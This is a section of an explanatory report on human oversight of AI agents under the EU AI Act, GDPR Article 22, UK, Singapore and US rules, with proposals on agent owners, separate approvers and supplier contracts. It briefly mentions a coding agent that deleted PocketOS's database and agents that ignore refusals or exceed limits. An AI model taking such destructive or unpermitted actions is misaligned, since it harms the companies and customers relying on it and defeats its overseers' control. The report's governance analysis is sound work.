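| US Medicare Advantage rules | Insurers that run these health plans | Refusals of care as medically unnecessary | Judge medical need with relevant expertise |

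### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The flight-crew experiment suggested that being aware of the bias may not help much on its own.

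*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to choose overseers who have competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and suspend the system if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. The Act does not transfer these duties from the company to the employee whom the company names as overseer.

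Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. A system already in use by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Companies update agents often, so many agents may lose this exemption, depending on which changes count as significant.

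The same regulation weakened a more general duty. Companies must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that staff have enough of it.

The invoice agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses. An agent that sifts job applications falls within them, even if a person approves each rejection. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, in the European Commission's view, human involvement "has no effect on the classification". This view comes from the Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers.

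Companies also lack an official standard for what counts as good oversight. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

### Automated decisions about people

GDPR Article 22 already generally prohibits an organisation from making a decision solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

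A company can't avoid the rule on fully automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision remains fully automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without influencing it. If a recruiter approved 300 of an agent's rejections in 20 minutes, or one every four seconds, it would be hard to argue that the recruiter had considered the applicants.

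The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant information. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* adds that the reviewer must actually use this authority. A recruiter who never changes a result may still be following this rule, since the agent could have been right every time, but the company should be able to show that the recruiter reviewed the results.

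A score produced by software can legally count as a decision in itself. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies on it heavily when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company whose recruiters nearly always follow an agent's ranking should therefore be careful about calling that ranking mere advice.

The UK has relaxed its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are in force. Companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions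 based on sensitive data such as health records.

Under UK law, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The law doesn't fully define meaningful involvement, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets the government add detail by regulation.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, wrote its framework specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations divide responsibility clearly among managers, technical teams, users and outside suppliers. It also recommends that they choose which checkpoints need human approval, train the reviewers and regularly audit whether their oversight works. Regular audits demand more than appointing an overseer, but no company has to follow this recommendation.

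The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 14, and few sector rules mention agents. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, named agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop and how to track what agents do. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's rules already require firms to supervise their business.

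Other US rules apply regardless of the technology a company uses. A Medicare Advantage insurer can't refuse care as medically unnecessary until a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise has reviewed the case. An agent could prepare the refusal, but a claims clerk without that expertise could not approve it.

### Do these laws make weak systems look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks many human oversight requirements do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from several countries and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also argued that by assuming people can, the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, an agency or supplier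 can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake, as in Elish's crumple zone.

Green proposes oversight by institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review this justification and decide whether to approve it.

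Research since then supports much of the first criticism. In the experiments with agents, people caught few of the mistakes, and *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, has also published a report on flawed assumptions about oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

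One reply is that governments should test oversight rather than stop requiring it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether overseers are effective. Checklists are cheap, but a reviewer who approves everything without reading it could still pass. Experiments would expose that reviewer but cost much more. *READY or Not* similarly proposes that before a company deploys an agent with human reviewers, it should measure how often their reviews succeed, or at least state the success rate it assumes.

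This reply accepts much of Green's argument, since Green also wants evidence that oversight works. But it leaves out the prior question of whether an organisation should use the system at all. Even if a hospital showed that its reviewers catch 90% of an agent's wrong refusals, patients could still object to an agent making the first decision.

Another reply to Green's criticism is that adding a human reviewer doesn't always reduce a company's legal obligations. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk however many people review its output, so the company still has to meet the other requirements. The criticism is stronger against GDPR Article 22, where adding a reviewer can lift the prohibition on solely automated decisions entirely. The protection then depends on whether the authorities can tell if reviewers are considering the decisions or just clicking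 to approve them.

Green's alternative would also be hard to apply in ordinary companies. Voters have an interest in whether a welfare office uses an algorithm, but they can't review every invoice agent. A company could adopt the principle by having someone outside the project decide whether the evidence justifies using the agent.

A reviewer who catches only a small share of an agent's mistakes can still be worth the cost, but having one is a poor reason to give the agent access to larger payments.

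### One owner for each agent

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible if the agent does something wrong. Wiles also recommends that companies set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work and design escalation so that it doesn't replace careful checking.

Naming the person responsible for an agent is easier than showing that they can oversee it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says companies often offer an organisation chart as evidence of the oversight Article 26 requires. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the overseer has been trained or can stop the agent. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model* likewise argues that most organisations have policies but no evidence that the authority in them is real. It cites a Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and HR leaders in which 64% considered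 AI and decision-making very important to their success, but only 5% thought they were leading in it.

The owner of the invoice agent might be the head of accounts payable. To answer for the agent, the owner must be able to restrict its permissions, read its logs, get more reviewers when the queue grows and switch it off without needing the sales department's agreement. The company can test the last of these by asking the owner to stop the agent on an ordinary morning and timing how long it takes. It should also name a new owner before the old one leaves, because an agent can keep running for months after the person who understood it has gone.

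Having an owner doesn't mean that the owner is to blame for everything. Suppose the agent sends money to a thief's account after a false change of bank details. Responsibility inside the company could fall like this:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The clerk had time to call the supplier but didn't | The clerk |
| The clerk had 200 changes to approve that day | The manager who set the workload |
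| The approval screen didn't show the old account number | The owner, who accepted the screen |
| The payment went out although the clerk had refused it | The team that runs the payment system |
| The software supplier had changed the model without notice | The owner, if the contract didn't require notice |

In most of these cases, an investigator who looked only at the approval log would find the clerk's name and might stop there.

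### Separate approvers

Someone other than the agent's owner should usually approve its riskiest actions. For an agent that pays invoices, a finance manager with no stake in paying them quickly is a better choice than the owner. The owner answers for how the agent works, and the finance manager answers for each payment decision.

When several people approve the same action, each can leave the checking to the others. The AI Act addresses this in the one case where it requires two people. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A company can require the same of its own approvers.

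### Contracts with suppliers

A company often buys the agent, its model and the systems it uses from different suppliers. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, three other companies had supplied the agent, the model and the hosting, but PocketOS's customers, which were car rental businesses, turned to PocketOS. A contract may let a company recover some of its losses from a supplier, but customers will still bring their problems to the company.

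For the invoice agent, the contract should cover at least:

- notice before the supplier changes the model or the agent's permissions
- access to logs that show each tool call and approval
- a stop control that the company can use without the supplier's help
- how quickly the supplier must report faults found at other customers
- who pays if the agent ignores a refusal or exceeds a limit

Suppliers may refuse to accept unlimited liability. If the supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees of €20,000 and the agent can send €400,000 a day, the company carries nearly all the risk. It could negotiate a higher cap, buy insurance or lower the agent's daily limit. Lowering the limit is usually quickest.

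EU law will require some of these agreements for high-risk systems. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a provider must agree in writing with the suppliers of most components on the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. A company can become a provider itself, for example by building an agent to sift CVs or putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system. It then takes on the design duties in Article 14 as well as a deployer's duties.

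Contracts are harder to arrange when an agent deals with agents from other companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one company governs all the agents, it can set every control itself. If several companies share a platform, they need to agree on common rules, because none of them can inspect or stop the others' agents. On the open internet, there may be nobody to make an agreement with. An invoice agent that negotiates with a regular supplier's sales agent can work under a contract that states which promises are binding. If an unknown agent makes an offer, an employee should find out who is behind that agent before the invoice agent accepts anything.
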